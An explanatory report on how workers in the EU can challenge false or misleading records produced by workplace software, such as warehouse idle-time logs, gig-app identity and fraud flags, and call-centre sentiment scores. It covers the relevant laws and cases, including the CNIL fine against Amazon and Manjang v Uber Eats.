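# How workers can contest AI-generated records of their conduct

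## What an AI-generated work record is and which laws apply to it

An AI-generated record is a log, flag, score, transcript or text about a worker's conduct that software produced or inferred. Examples include a warehouse scanner's log of a worker's pauses, a fraud flag from a delivery app, a program's score for a customer-service call and a chatbot's write-up of a meeting for a manager. Some of this software uses machine learning and some only does arithmetic on timestamps, and a worker who receives a warning often cannot tell which kind produced it.

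These records are inputs to algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. On app-based platforms, algorithmic management can lead to deactivation, the suspension or removal of a worker's account. When a record is false or misleading, the worker needs contestability, the practical ability to challenge a record or decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Several European Union laws are relevant to contestability, but only some of them are in effect in December 2026.

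### One record, from scanner to warning

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse picker, who collects items for orders, carries a handheld scanner that identifies the picker by login and timestamps each item. At 10:12 the scanner loses its connection and logs the picker out. It still beeps at every barcode, but the system no longer links the scans to anyone. The picker notices at 10:46 and logs back in.

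In the first stage, capture, a device turns conduct into data. The picker's record now shows a logout at 10:12, a login at 10:46 and no scans in between. These entries are accurate in a narrow sense, because the session did end.

The next step is inference, where software turns the data into a statement about conduct. A rule treats any long gap between scans as idle time, so it computes 34 idle minutes. The error arises at this step because whoever wrote the rule assumed that pickers are always logged in while they work. In more complex systems, a statistical model makes the inference and produces, for example, a probability of fraud or a politeness score.

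The entry "Idle, 34 min" stays in the picker's file and feeds into a weekly total, a ranking and a supervisor's screen. The scans not assigned to any worker would prove the mistake, but only while the company keeps them. If it deletes raw logs after a month and keeps totals for a year, the total will still count those 34 minutes as idle for months after the evidence is gone.

The decision comes last. The company's software flags every idle period over 30 minutes, and a supervisor who has no other information issues a written warning.

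Fixing an error at one stage does not automatically fix it at the others. If the supervisor withdraws the warning, the 34 minutes stay in the weekly total and may count against the picker again. If someone corrects the total, the warning stays on file until someone reopens it. If nobody checks the scanner, the same thing will happen to the next person who carries it.

### Fabricated and distorted records

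The picker's idle period is a fabricated record, meaning a record of something that did not happen. A dropped connection can produce one without anyone intending it. A distorted record describes something that did happen, but is misleading because of wrong measurement, wrong inference or missing context. For example, if a second picker stands still for 34 minutes because the conveyor has jammed, "Idle, 34 min" is an accurate measurement but a misleading ground for discipline.

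One incident can produce both true and false entries. The first picker did log out, but the idle period that software inferred from the logout never happened. A worker who can identify the exact false statement will therefore get further than one who disputes "the data" in general. The first picker needs the idle period deleted, while the second needs a note about the jam added to the record.

### Contesting a decision is different from recourse

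A worker with a bad score can try to earn a better one or try to show that the score is wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls the first response recourse and the second contestability. Recourse treats the decision as valid and offers a way to change it, as when a rejected loan applicant pays off old debts, applies again and gets the loan. Contestability starts from the presumption that the decision may be wrong and involves looking for evidence to overturn it. For the picker, recourse means scanning faster and pausing less, which leaves the 34 minutes on the record and tacitly concedes that they happened. An employer can offer generous recourse, such as a screen full of tips for raising a score, without giving workers any way to contest the score.

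The paper formally defines the difference between the two pickers. Let *y* be 1 if a person has the property the decision-maker cares about (here, stopping work without good reason) and 0 if not. The *normatively correct* decision equals *y*, so the employer warns everyone who stopped without good reason and nobody else. But the employer cannot observe *y* directly, so it has to use measured features *x*, such as idle minutes, and warn when the probability *p*(*x*) that *y* = 1 exceeds some threshold τ. The threshold sets how much risk of a wrongful warning the employer accepts. A decision that follows this rule with the true features and the true probabilities is *epistemically correct*. Real employers have only stored features *x̃*, which may be wrong, and an estimated model *p̂*, so they warn when *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ.

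Suppose the true and estimated probabilities both pass τ at 30 idle minutes. The first picker's true *x* is 0 but the stored *x̃* is 34, so the employer issues a warning that the true features do not justify, and the decision is epistemically contestable. For the second picker, *x* and *x̃* are both 34, so based on idle minutes alone, the employer's rule requires a warning. But *y* is 0, because a jammed conveyor is a good reason to stop. This warning is normatively contestable, and the system did not measure the evidence against it.

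Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should lead decision-makers to reverse a decision by their own standards. Incorrect feature values are relevant to the first picker's case, and neglected overruling evidence is relevant to the second's. The third kind, predictive multiplicity, occurs when several equally well-supported models make conflicting predictions about the same person. It is more relevant to statistical fraud and call scores than to timestamps.

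Explanations of the model help workers much less than their advocates hoped. A common type, the counterfactual explanation, describes the smallest change that would have produced another result. The picker would learn that 29 idle minutes would have brought no warning, which doesn't help them, whereas the scan log would settle the matter. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations, even combined with human intuition, can expose an error in some case similar to the person's but don't give sufficient grounds for overturning the decision in the person's own case.

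The framework has limits for employment. It holds decision-makers to their own principles, so it doesn't cover a picker's complaint that the 30-minute limit is too harsh or that pickers shouldn't be timed at all. The paper sets such complaints aside because most disputes over algorithmic decisions never reach a court and end in negotiation, where it helps to appeal to the decision-maker's own rule. This works only if the employer wants to apply its rule correctly, and the paper concedes that decision-makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that people could use against them. The definitions also require *y* to stand for a fact, such as whether a picker stopped work. There may be no such fact about whether a call-centre agent showed enough empathy.

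### What a worker needs

To get rid of the warning and its effects, the picker needs five things:

1. To know of the record. A picker who hears only that performance is below standard has no reason to think of a scanner at 10:12.
2. To see it, with enough of the underlying data to find the error. "Idle, 34 min" does not help much; the logout time and the unattributed scans do.
3. To correct it, by deletion, amendment or added context, everywhere the company has copied it.
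4. To have the decision reconsidered by someone who looks at the corrected record and has the authority to change the outcome.
5. To obtain a remedy for what the decision has already cost, such as lost shifts, a withheld bonus or a closed account.

A right that meets one of these needs can leave the others unmet. A full copy of the file is little use if nobody has to amend it, and a reviewer who reads the same uncorrected entry will probably reach the same result. Deactivated drivers also start looking for the record behind the decision only after it has been made and their income has stopped.

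### How common these systems are

The most recent European figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, an EU opinion survey, published by the European Commission on 14 October 2026. It covered small and medium-sized enterprises and mid-caps, the companies just above them in size. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of them use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. The 42% covers both customer chatbots and systems that time pickers, so the breakdown by use is more informative: 47% for customer service, 36% for monitoring performance and productivity, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling.

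EUbusiness reports the 36% as a share of all the companies interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports all three uses as shares of the companies that already have such tools. Only the second reading is consistent, because 47% of all companies cannot use the tools for customer service if only 42% use them at all. That means about 15% of the surveyed companies (36% of 42%) monitor performance this way. This is a share of companies, not of workers, and it leaves out the largest employers, who run many of the biggest warehouses.

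Workers' answers suggest wider exposure. In a survey of more than 70,000 workers across all 27 EU member states, 37% said that employers use AI and other tools to monitor working hours (European Commission, 2025). "Other tools" could include a plain electronic time clock, so the figure is an upper bound on AI monitoring of hours.

Platform work adds another large group, about 43 million people in the EU who work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The article also cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third of those workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group said the platform later cleared them. These are workers' own reports from one American state, but they suggest that wrongful deactivation is not rare.

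In the Eurobarometer, 90% of companies said that people make the decisions, and companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated. These figures matter legally because Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation applies to solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement. The figures are weaker evidence about accuracy. For example, a company would count the picker's warning as a human decision because a supervisor signed it, even though its only basis was an entry made by software.

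### The laws and their status in December 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act are EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state. The Platform Work Directive is a directive, which requires member states to write certain rules into their own law by a set date. Until a state has done so, a worker generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

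| Law | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Anyone whose personal data an organisation handles: employees, the self-employed, job applicants | In application since May 2018 |
| Amendments to the GDPR | The same people | Pending; the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 |
| AI Act, employment category of Annex III | Workers and applicants whom employers select, monitor or evaluate with AI systems | In force since August 2024; the EU has postponed the duties for this category to December 2027 |
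| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital labour platforms | National law due by 2 December 2026; 4 of 27 states met the date |
| Quality Jobs Act | Planned to extend rules on algorithmic management to conventional employment | The Commission had not proposed it by 30 November 2026 and hoped to do so in early December |

The GDPR applies most broadly. A scan log tied to a login is personal data, and so is the idle time that software computes from it, whether or not the software counts as AI. But a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules, as Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. The picker can use the GDPR to contest the false 34 minutes, but it offers much less help against the 30-minute limit.

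The GDPR may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces the member states' common position on simplifying the rules for data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. The amendments become law only once the Council and the European Parliament agree on one text, and until then the existing rights still apply.

The AI Act classifies systems that evaluate workers as high-risk because they are on its list of sensitive uses. It places duties on the companies that supply these systems and on deployers, the organisations that use them, here usually the employer. Aloisi and De Stefano note that the Act does not cover algorithmic management tools outside its definition of AI. That definition requires a system to be able to infer outputs from inputs, and it excludes software that only executes rules people wrote. A rule that subtracts 10:12 from 10:46 would probably fall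 outside the Act altogether, even after the postponed duties take effect in December 2027.

Platform workers have the most specific protection on paper. The EU directive on gig work gives them information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's transparency duties for algorithms as the EU's first.

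Most of these workers are still waiting for the directive's protections because all but four EU states missed the deadline to implement it, as Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Haász adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive and that about ten more states had finished consultations or published work plans. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine states for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a late whistle-blower law, but a fine does not help a courier whose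 account is closed in the meantime.

The Quality Jobs Act is meant to close the gap for everyone else, including the warehouse picker. Aloisi and De Stefano want it to guarantee independent human review and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. Even if the Commission adopts its proposal in December 2026, the Parliament and the Council must still negotiate it.

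## How tracking and fraud checks misrecord warehouse and gig work

The hypothetical picker's 34 idle minutes resemble entries that Amazon employees have had to explain. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports that in the company's US warehouses, scanners suddenly log out, conveyors stop and some work leaves no scans. Warehouse systems mostly misrecord time, whereas delivery and ride-hailing apps can also misrecord who a worker is and whether they are honest, and workers can lose their accounts because of these mistakes.

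### How scans become a rate and "time off task"

Amazon warehouse workers log in by scanning their badges, and items, shelves, workstations and totes (the crates that hold goods) also have barcodes. Every scan records the barcode, the time and the worker's login. Software uses these records to calculate two figures about each worker.

The *rate* is the number of tasks a worker completes per hour. In the forum posts that Cheon and Erickson read, workers said the standard was over 200 items an hour for a newly hired picker and 420 in peak season. A picker has 18 seconds per item at 200 an hour and less than nine seconds at 420.

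Software calculates *time off task* from the gaps between a worker's scans. In a simplified version of the calculation, it adds up every gap longer than a set limit and reports the total.

One stoppage can damage both a worker's rate and their time-off-task record. Suppose a picker who normally handles 300 items an hour loses 20 minutes to a jammed conveyor. That hour's rate drops to 200, and the same 20 minutes appear as time off task. To finish a ten-hour shift at an average of 300, the picker has to work the other nine hours at about 311. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures the picker's performance only if the picker controls the pace.

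### What Amazon workers described

Cheon began following three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers in September 2020 and interviewed 16 of their members, for 81 minutes on average. The interviewees, none of them managers, worked at 16 warehouses in 12 US states, mostly as pickers, packers or stowers (who put incoming goods on shelves). Nearly all said that the tracking system often failed to reflect what they had done.

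Log-outs were one cause. A worker explained that scanners sometimes require a new login after a certain time, and that people may find this out only when they are already on their way to pick something. Another worker said that when the conveyor stops, the system still counts shipments that miss their deadline, so the worker's count of misses goes up even though nobody could have processed the orders. These accounts closely match the two hypothetical pickers, one logged out and one standing at a jammed belt.

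Some errors had no obvious cause. The system recorded an hour of one employee's work as a break, and a manager came to ask about it. Another employee said that a full hour could be deducted for clocking out a minute late.

Other complaints were about how Amazon defines its figures. One picker said the rate calculation includes the 15-minute break, so workers have to make up the missed items during the rest of the shift. The picker also said the system gives too little credit for large or awkward items. Correcting the data would fix neither problem, because the entries are accurate under Amazon's definitions.

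A large part of warehouse work produces no scans. Workers call receiving, stowing, picking and packing "direct" labour, and the system tracks these tasks closely. "Indirect" labour includes restocking stations, clearing empty totes and training new colleagues. One trainer said that the computer showed them as doing nothing. The trainer has to enter a labour code by hand to keep this work from counting as time off task. For other indirect jobs a manager enters the code, so a tote runner's work may be recorded as idleness if the manager forgets.

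Workers said that after a gap of somewhere between two and five minutes, they may have to account for the time to a manager, which one interviewee called "bridging" the dead time. The same person said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant termination. A stower recalled that when managers asked about 20 minutes of inactivity, they sometimes accepted the explanation and sometimes gave a verbal warning for something that was not the stower's fault. The burden of proof is on the worker, who has to remember a few particular minutes in a shift of thousands of similar movements.

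The outcome then depends heavily on the manager, who can clear an entry, let it stand, edit a worker's activity or create new entries. The employee whose hour of work appeared as a break got it corrected and credited a good relationship with management, adding that such an error could cause trouble for others. Another interviewee said that managers also edit the data to protect themselves. Managers are judged partly on throughput per hour, the total volume divided by the total hours, so hiding hours makes their results look better. If that is right, a log that looks machine-generated may contain changes a manager made for reasons unrelated to the worker's conduct.

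Managers have some reason to doubt what workers tell them, because Cheon and Erickson also found that workers deliberately produce false records. These include:

- Logging out of the scanner for about five minutes, so that the system gives a badly spread-out picking route to somebody else and assigns a better one at the next login.
- Printing copies of item and shelf barcodes and scanning them in one place instead of walking to each shelf.
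- Scanning one book and its shelf ten times, then putting ten identical books away together.
- Asking a colleague to scan an item at one's station during a short absence.

Pickers can end a scanner session to get a shorter route, so a picker whose faulty scanner drops the session can look as if they logged out on purpose. Both cases leave much the same record, a logout followed by a gap, and a supervisor can't tell them apart from a screen that shows only idle minutes. A technical log showing the cause of the disconnection could distinguish them.

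The study is better evidence of how false entries arise than of how often they do. Cheon recruited interviewees from forums where people go partly to complain, had no access to the warehouses or their data, and finished the observations in June 2022. Managers might have described the edits differently. But the interviewees came from sixteen sites and agreed on the main points: the system measures scans, it misses some work, and a manager decides whether to accept a worker's explanation.

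### The French decision on Amazon's indicators

In France, a regulator questioned whether Amazon should record such short gaps at all. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) announces a €32 million fine that the French data protection authority imposed on Amazon France Logistique on 27 December 2023. CNIL had investigated after press reports and complaints from employees. It objected to three indicators based on scanner data:

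- "Stow Machine Gun" signals an error when a worker stows an item less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the previous one.
- "Idle time" signals that a scanner has been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signals interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

CNIL accepted that Amazon needed detailed tracking of its goods but held that these indicators had no lawful basis under the GDPR. It reasoned that such precise measurement could require employees to justify every pause, however short, which is what the American workers had described. CNIL also found that Amazon broke the GDPR's data minimisation rule, which lets an organisation hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Amazon had kept all the data and the resulting statistics on every employee for 31 days.

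Amazon's objections succeeded in part. On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the indicators were lawful and reduced the fine to €15 million, as ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026) reports. The court found that the indicators went no further than the company's legitimate interests required and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy or working conditions. But it upheld the finding about 31-day retention.

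PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court regarded Stow Machine Gun as a way to find handling errors and did not think it forced anyone to work at a particular speed. The court accepted the idle-time indicator because it starts only after ten consecutive minutes without a scan during direct tasks and does not govern statutory breaks.

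CNIL described the third indicator, latency, as any interruption between one and ten minutes, but according to PPC Land, the court considered an indicator that covers only the periods immediately before and after scheduled breaks. That is much narrower monitoring, so it would be risky to read the ruling as permission to log every short gap in a shift.

After the original fine, Amazon called CNIL's conclusions factually incorrect and said that warehouse management systems were standard in the industry. It said it used the idle-time indicator to spot supply-chain failures, including ones that might endanger safety. It still promised to drop Stow Machine Gun and to raise the idle-time limit from 10 to 30 minutes. The higher limit should reduce false alarms, since a 15-minute conveyor jam would no longer trigger the indicator.

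Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* describes the idle-time indicator at Amazon France as registering an interruption "with no justification" once ten minutes pass without data. The scanner doesn't record reasons, so the absence of a justification is an inference. If a long gap is mainly a sign that something has gone wrong in the warehouse, there is little reason to attribute it to the worker.

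Neither CNIL nor the court measured how many idle-time entries were wrong. They considered whether Amazon could collect and keep the data, and a lawful indicator can still produce a false entry. The retention ruling may make some errors harder to prove. CNIL suggested that weekly statistics would be enough for appraising employees. These reveal much less of a worker's day, but they leave the worker without raw logs, like the hypothetical picker.

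### How identity checks work

Many gig apps check workers' identity with a selfie because they have no supervisor who knows the workers by sight. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026), a study of India's gig economy, found platforms using selfie verification and location tracking to prevent fraud. Such fraud does occur. For example, someone who has failed a background check can borrow or rent another person's account.

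A typical check compares a new selfie with a photo already on file. A model converts each face into a list of numbers, and the software calculates a similarity score *s* from the two lists. It accepts the selfie if *s* is at least a threshold *t* and otherwise flags a mismatch. The score will be lower for an impostor, but bad light, a new beard, a cheap camera or an old profile photo can also lower it for the right person. Raising *t* therefore catches more impostors but also rejects more genuine workers.

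A check with low error rates can still accuse many innocent people, because impostors are rare. Suppose a hypothetical platform runs 10,000 checks, 100 of them on impostors. The software catches 95% of the impostors and wrongly rejects 1% of the genuine workers.

- It correctly flags 95 of the 100 impostors.
- It wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 genuine workers.
- Of the 194 flags, 99 are false, or 51%.

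So about half of the flagged couriers are innocent, even though the software gets about 99% of all checks right. A manager who hears that the system is "99% accurate" might reasonably but wrongly conclude that a flagged courier is almost certainly an impostor.

If π is the share of checks that involve impostors, *c* the share of impostors caught and *f* the share of genuine workers rejected, then the share of flags that wrongly flag genuine workers is (1 − π)*f* / [π*c* + (1 − π)*f*]. This share depends strongly on π, which a platform may not know.

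| Impostors per 10,000 checks | Correct flags | False flags | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 500 | 475 | 95 | 17% |

A success in fighting fraud therefore makes each remaining flag less reliable, unless the company also improves the software or adjusts the threshold.

Many causes of false mismatches persist from one selfie to the next, so asking for another selfie may add very little evidence. A worker whose profile photo is ten years old will probably fail again a minute later, as will one whose face the model handles badly. The worker's file then shows two mismatches, which looks more damning than one. If errors were independent, meaning that one failure did not make the next more likely, requiring two mismatches in a row would cut the false flags from 99 to about one while still catching 90 impostors.

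An average error rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose 1,100 of the 9,900 genuine checks are on members of a group for whom the software fails 5% of the time, while it fails 0.5% of the time for everyone else. That produces 55 false flags in the group and 44 outside it, again 99 in total. The overall error rate is still 1%, but the group receives more than half of the false flags despite making up only a ninth of the genuine checks.

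### Manjang v Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019, brought the best-known dispute over a selfie check. The app began asking him for selfies often, sometimes several times a day. In 2021 he lost access to his account, and Uber Eats cited "continued mismatches" between the photos. Manjang said the selfies were of him and brought a race discrimination claim in a British employment tribunal. The App Drivers and Couriers Union and Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, supported the case.

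Uber failed to get the claim struck out and settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, before a full hearing. Manjang had by then returned to work on the platform. Uber denied that automated facial verification had caused Manjang's temporary loss of access. It said its identity check included robust human review, so that software alone did not make decisions about someone's livelihood.

Because the case settled, the tribunal never ruled on whether the software had misidentified Manjang or performed worse on Black faces, so the case provides no error rate. It shows how little information a worker may have to contest a decision. The phrase "continued mismatches" leaves out the scores, the threshold and the photos involved, and Uber's later statement disputed that face verification was the cause. If the mismatches were false, each was a fabricated record because it recorded an impostor who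 did not exist.

### Location data and suspected fraud

Checks on routes and trips require more steps of inference. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber temporarily suspended some drivers whom its systems flagged as taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares, and others flagged as accepting trips they did not intend to complete.

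A detour check might use the position that a driver's phone reports every few seconds. Software joins the points into a route, compares its length with the expected length, and flags the trip if the excess is too large or occurs too often. Errors can enter at each step. Between tall buildings, a phone may report positions a street or two away, which creates a fabricated record of distance that nobody drove. The record can also be distorted, as when a driver travels nine kilometres instead of six because a bridge is closed and the software labels the detour as fraud.

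"Unnecessary" and "without intending to complete" are claims about a driver's reasons, which GPS does not measure. A driver who accepts a trip and then cancels may be manipulating the app, or may have a flat tyre. Many cancellations in a week make manipulation more likely, but repeated breakdowns would produce the same pattern. To contest such a flag effectively, the driver needs to know which trips the software counted and find evidence from outside the app, such as a road-closure notice or a garage bill.

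Kumar and Narayanan found a related problem in India, where workers described being penalized for delays caused by traffic. Their study rests on interviews with 16 gig workers and 21 other people with a stake in the industry, so it is weak evidence of how common these penalties are. The workers mostly sought help through the app's chat, which dealt badly with complicated matters such as penalties and deactivations.

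### The fine against Uber and the company's reply

The examples of detours and uncompleted trips come from an investigation into Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022. It began with a collective complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*. The Dutch data protection authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company just under €825 million. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority found Uber had used automated systems to deactivate drivers without properly informing them or providing adequate human review.

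Uber is appealing. According to Euronext, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. The authority also found that computers had permanently deactivated some drivers with low customer ratings, but Uber replied that it had never automated such decisions. Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) adds that, according to Uber, its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute its decisions. In the Amsterdam courts, drivers had already contested the extent of human involvement at Uber and its competitor Ola.

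The fine concerns how Uber made these decisions. Deactivating even a guilty driver in the way the authority described would be unlawful, so the size of the fine doesn't show how many of the suspected drivers were innocent. A brief suspension doesn't clear Uber either, because a driver who gets the account back after two days has still lost two days' income, and the fraud flag may remain on file.

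### When the false statement comes from a customer

Some false accusations in a worker's file come from customers rather than software. Customers rate drivers and couriers and report dangerous driving, rudeness, missing food or suspected drunkenness. The platform's software sorts the reports into categories, attaches them to accounts and may trigger a suspension. Xinhua reports that low ratings could lead to automatic suspension at Uber, and persistently low ones to permanent deactivation.

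Three invented cases show why the origin of the error matters to the person who has to contest it:

- A passenger writes that the driver looked tired and should get some rest. A keyword rule files this as a report of drowsy driving and creates a safety flag. The passenger's statement was harmless, and the software misclassified it.
- A passenger correctly reports dangerous driving but selects the wrong trip from a list, and the flag goes to a driver who was somewhere else. Neither the category nor the description is wrong, only the name.
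- A passenger who wants a refund falsely claims that the driver was drunk. The software files the complaint in the right category, under the right driver.

The original message would clear the driver who looked tired, and trip data would clear the driver who was somewhere else. The driver falsely accused of drinking is in a much worse position, because a full copy of the file would contain only the customer's lie, correctly transcribed. The platform could say that its record is accurate because a customer did make that complaint. The driver needs evidence about the trip itself, such as dashcam footage or a prompt breath test, and may have neither by the time the platform suspends them.

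Better software would help with misclassified complaints but do little about invented ones. If one passenger in 5,000 makes up a serious complaint, a thousand drivers who each make 3,000 trips a year will face 600 false complaints between them annually, even if the software makes no mistakes. The platform is still responsible for how it handles those complaints. It can let the software convert a single sentence into "safety incident: 1" and act on that number, or it can treat the complaint as an unproven allegation, check the customer's history of refund claims and ask the driver for an account before suspending anyone.

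Platforms have a reason to act quickly. If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk, waiting a week for a full investigation could put other passengers at risk. That justifies a short suspension while someone checks the report, but not leaving an unverified allegation in the driver's file as though it were a finding.

Ratings are also hard to contest because there is often no fact to check them against. If a driver receives 92 five-star ratings and eight one-star ratings over 100 trips, the average is 4.68. Some of the customers who gave one star may have been angry about the fare, the traffic or an item the restaurant left out. Because the average is calculated correctly, the driver would have to show that particular ratings were about something outside their control.

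### How many deactivated workers are later cleared

*The Gig Trap* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) offers some evidence on how often deactivations turn out to be wrong. It contains the Texas survey that Simet and Bacciarelli cite, which covered 127 platform workers and was part of a wider investigation of seven companies, including Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Amazon Flex. The platforms later cleared nearly half of the deactivated respondents of wrongdoing, but only about 40 respondents had been deactivated.

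With so few people, chance alone could move the result by about 15 percentage points either way, even in a random sample of deactivated workers. The share cleared can also differ from the share who were innocent. Some people with good cases stay deactivated because they give up or never learn enough to argue. Others may get their accounts back because the platform needs drivers or cannot prove its suspicion. The result is similar to the 51% in the identity-check example only by coincidence, since that figure comes from invented inputs and the survey covers deactivations for every reason.

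The survey also does not separate failed selfies and misread routes from false complaints, so it cannot show how many of these deactivations better software would have prevented. Still, a few unlucky cases can't easily explain a reversal rate near one half, particularly since a study of deactivated drivers in Seattle supports the same conclusion.

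## How call scoring and AI-written text misrecord office work

A worker can usually test a scan log or a failed selfie check against a physical fact, such as where a parcel was or whose face was in the photo. Records of office work more often concern language: how an agent handled a call, what somebody admitted in a meeting, whether a year's work was good. They are harder to disprove because the employer may have deleted the recording, or people could reasonably disagree about the assessment.

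### How software scores a call

Call scoring starts with speech recognition, which turns the audio into text. A classifier then labels what happened in the call, such as whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity. It often also labels sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the words or voice seem. A formula combines the labels into a score for the call. The employer averages these scores over a month and may tie a bonus to the result.

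Suppose an insurer gives a call ten points for each of six required steps and up to 40 for sentiment, and pays agents a bonus for an average of 80. A widow rings to close her husband's account. The agent completes all six steps, but the speech recogniser garbles the sentence confirming the address, so the classifier marks that step as missing. The transcript is also full of words like "died", "sorry" and "cancel", and the call gets only 28 points for sentiment. The call scores 78 in total, but would have scored 88 with a correct transcript.

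The record of a missing step is fabricated, and the agent can disprove it by playing the recording. The sentiment score is harder to contest because the conversation really was sad, and the dispute is about whether an agent should lose points for that. Someone who works on the bereavement line all month could lose points on almost every call.

Employers have a reasonable argument for automated scoring, since supervisors hear very few calls. *The Quality Intelligence Revolution*, from the contact-centre software company Webex, promotes transcription, sentiment analysis and AI scoring of every interaction instead of 2% or 3% of them. Scoring every call removes the luck of which calls are chosen. If an agent's call scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of ten randomly chosen calls will typically be off by about 15/√10, or 4.7 points, through that luck alone.

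Averaging scores over many calls does not remove bias. If the software takes five points off every call because it handles the agent's accent badly, the average over 500 calls will still be five points too low. That average will also look more trustworthy than a supervisor's review of ten calls because it is based on so much more data.

### The UK call-centre study

The best recent evidence on how this affects workers is in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026). Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers across multiple UK call centres in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of the agents surveyed were under constant voice recording. Such recording typically, but not necessarily, includes sentiment analysis, so the share of agents whose calls software scores for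 sentiment may be somewhat lower.

The representatives said sentiment-related metrics can change the variable part of pay by up to 40%. For an agent who normally earns a £500 monthly bonus, that would be a change of up to £200.

Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Managers and outside developers typically told them that it analyses only the technical content of a conversation. Many representatives doubted this and suspected that tone might also count, and that the software might react to accents or disadvantage neurodiverse employees. Because the workers didn't know the scoring criteria, they couldn't tell why they had lost points or what to do about it.

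A drop in scores doesn't prove the software is wrong, because it may apply a stricter standard than the old supervisor did or pick up problems on calls that nobody used to hear. The study relies on what workers and their representatives reported, so it can't establish which explanation is right or how many scores are wrong. The workers who were losing money over their scores couldn't establish this either.

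In some call centres employees can ask a manager to review a negatively scored call, but in others a review is hard to get. Many managers seemed to have only a limited understanding of how the algorithms work. They can still catch some errors without understanding the software. A manager who plays back the widow's call can hear the agent confirm the address, but may have no idea why the sentiment score was 28.

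Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the tools where they could challenge scores more easily and managers could correct mistakes. This is evidence that the process seemed fairer to workers, not that the reviews reached the right answer. Call centres with good review procedures may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

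Some sentiment tools are illegal in the EU. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk systems does not affect it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, national authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

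According to the European Commission's *Recital 44* page, the lawmakers doubted that the technology works, partly because its reliability is limited and people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also pointed to the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

The ban is narrower than it sounds. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confine it to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's physical characteristics or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of typing. The guidelines are not binding on courts, but they contain several examples close to office work:

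| What the software does | Status under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Infers a call-centre agent's anger from voice or webcam | Prohibited |
| Does the same only for the agent's own training, with results kept from HR and no effect on the working relationship | Allowed |
| Infers emotional tone from the voices and images in a team's video calls | Prohibited |
| Infers emotions from the way an employee types | Prohibited |
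| Infers emotions from written text | Outside the ban |
| Detects a raised voice without inferring an emotion | Outside the ban |
| Infers a customer's anger from their voice | Outside the ban |

Calling the result an "attitude" instead of an emotion does not avoid the prohibition. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also lists tracking call-centre employees' emotions as an example of a banned use.

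The exemption for text leaves a large gap in the ban. The Commission's example is software that assesses the tone of an article, but the exemption probably also covers a tool that classifies only the transcript of a call, because it doesn't use the sound of the voice. An employer could then lawfully label an agent "negative" for their word choice but not for their pitch. British agents were assured that the software looks only at content. In the EU, whether that was true would help decide whether the tool is legal, but an agent who sees only a score can't check.

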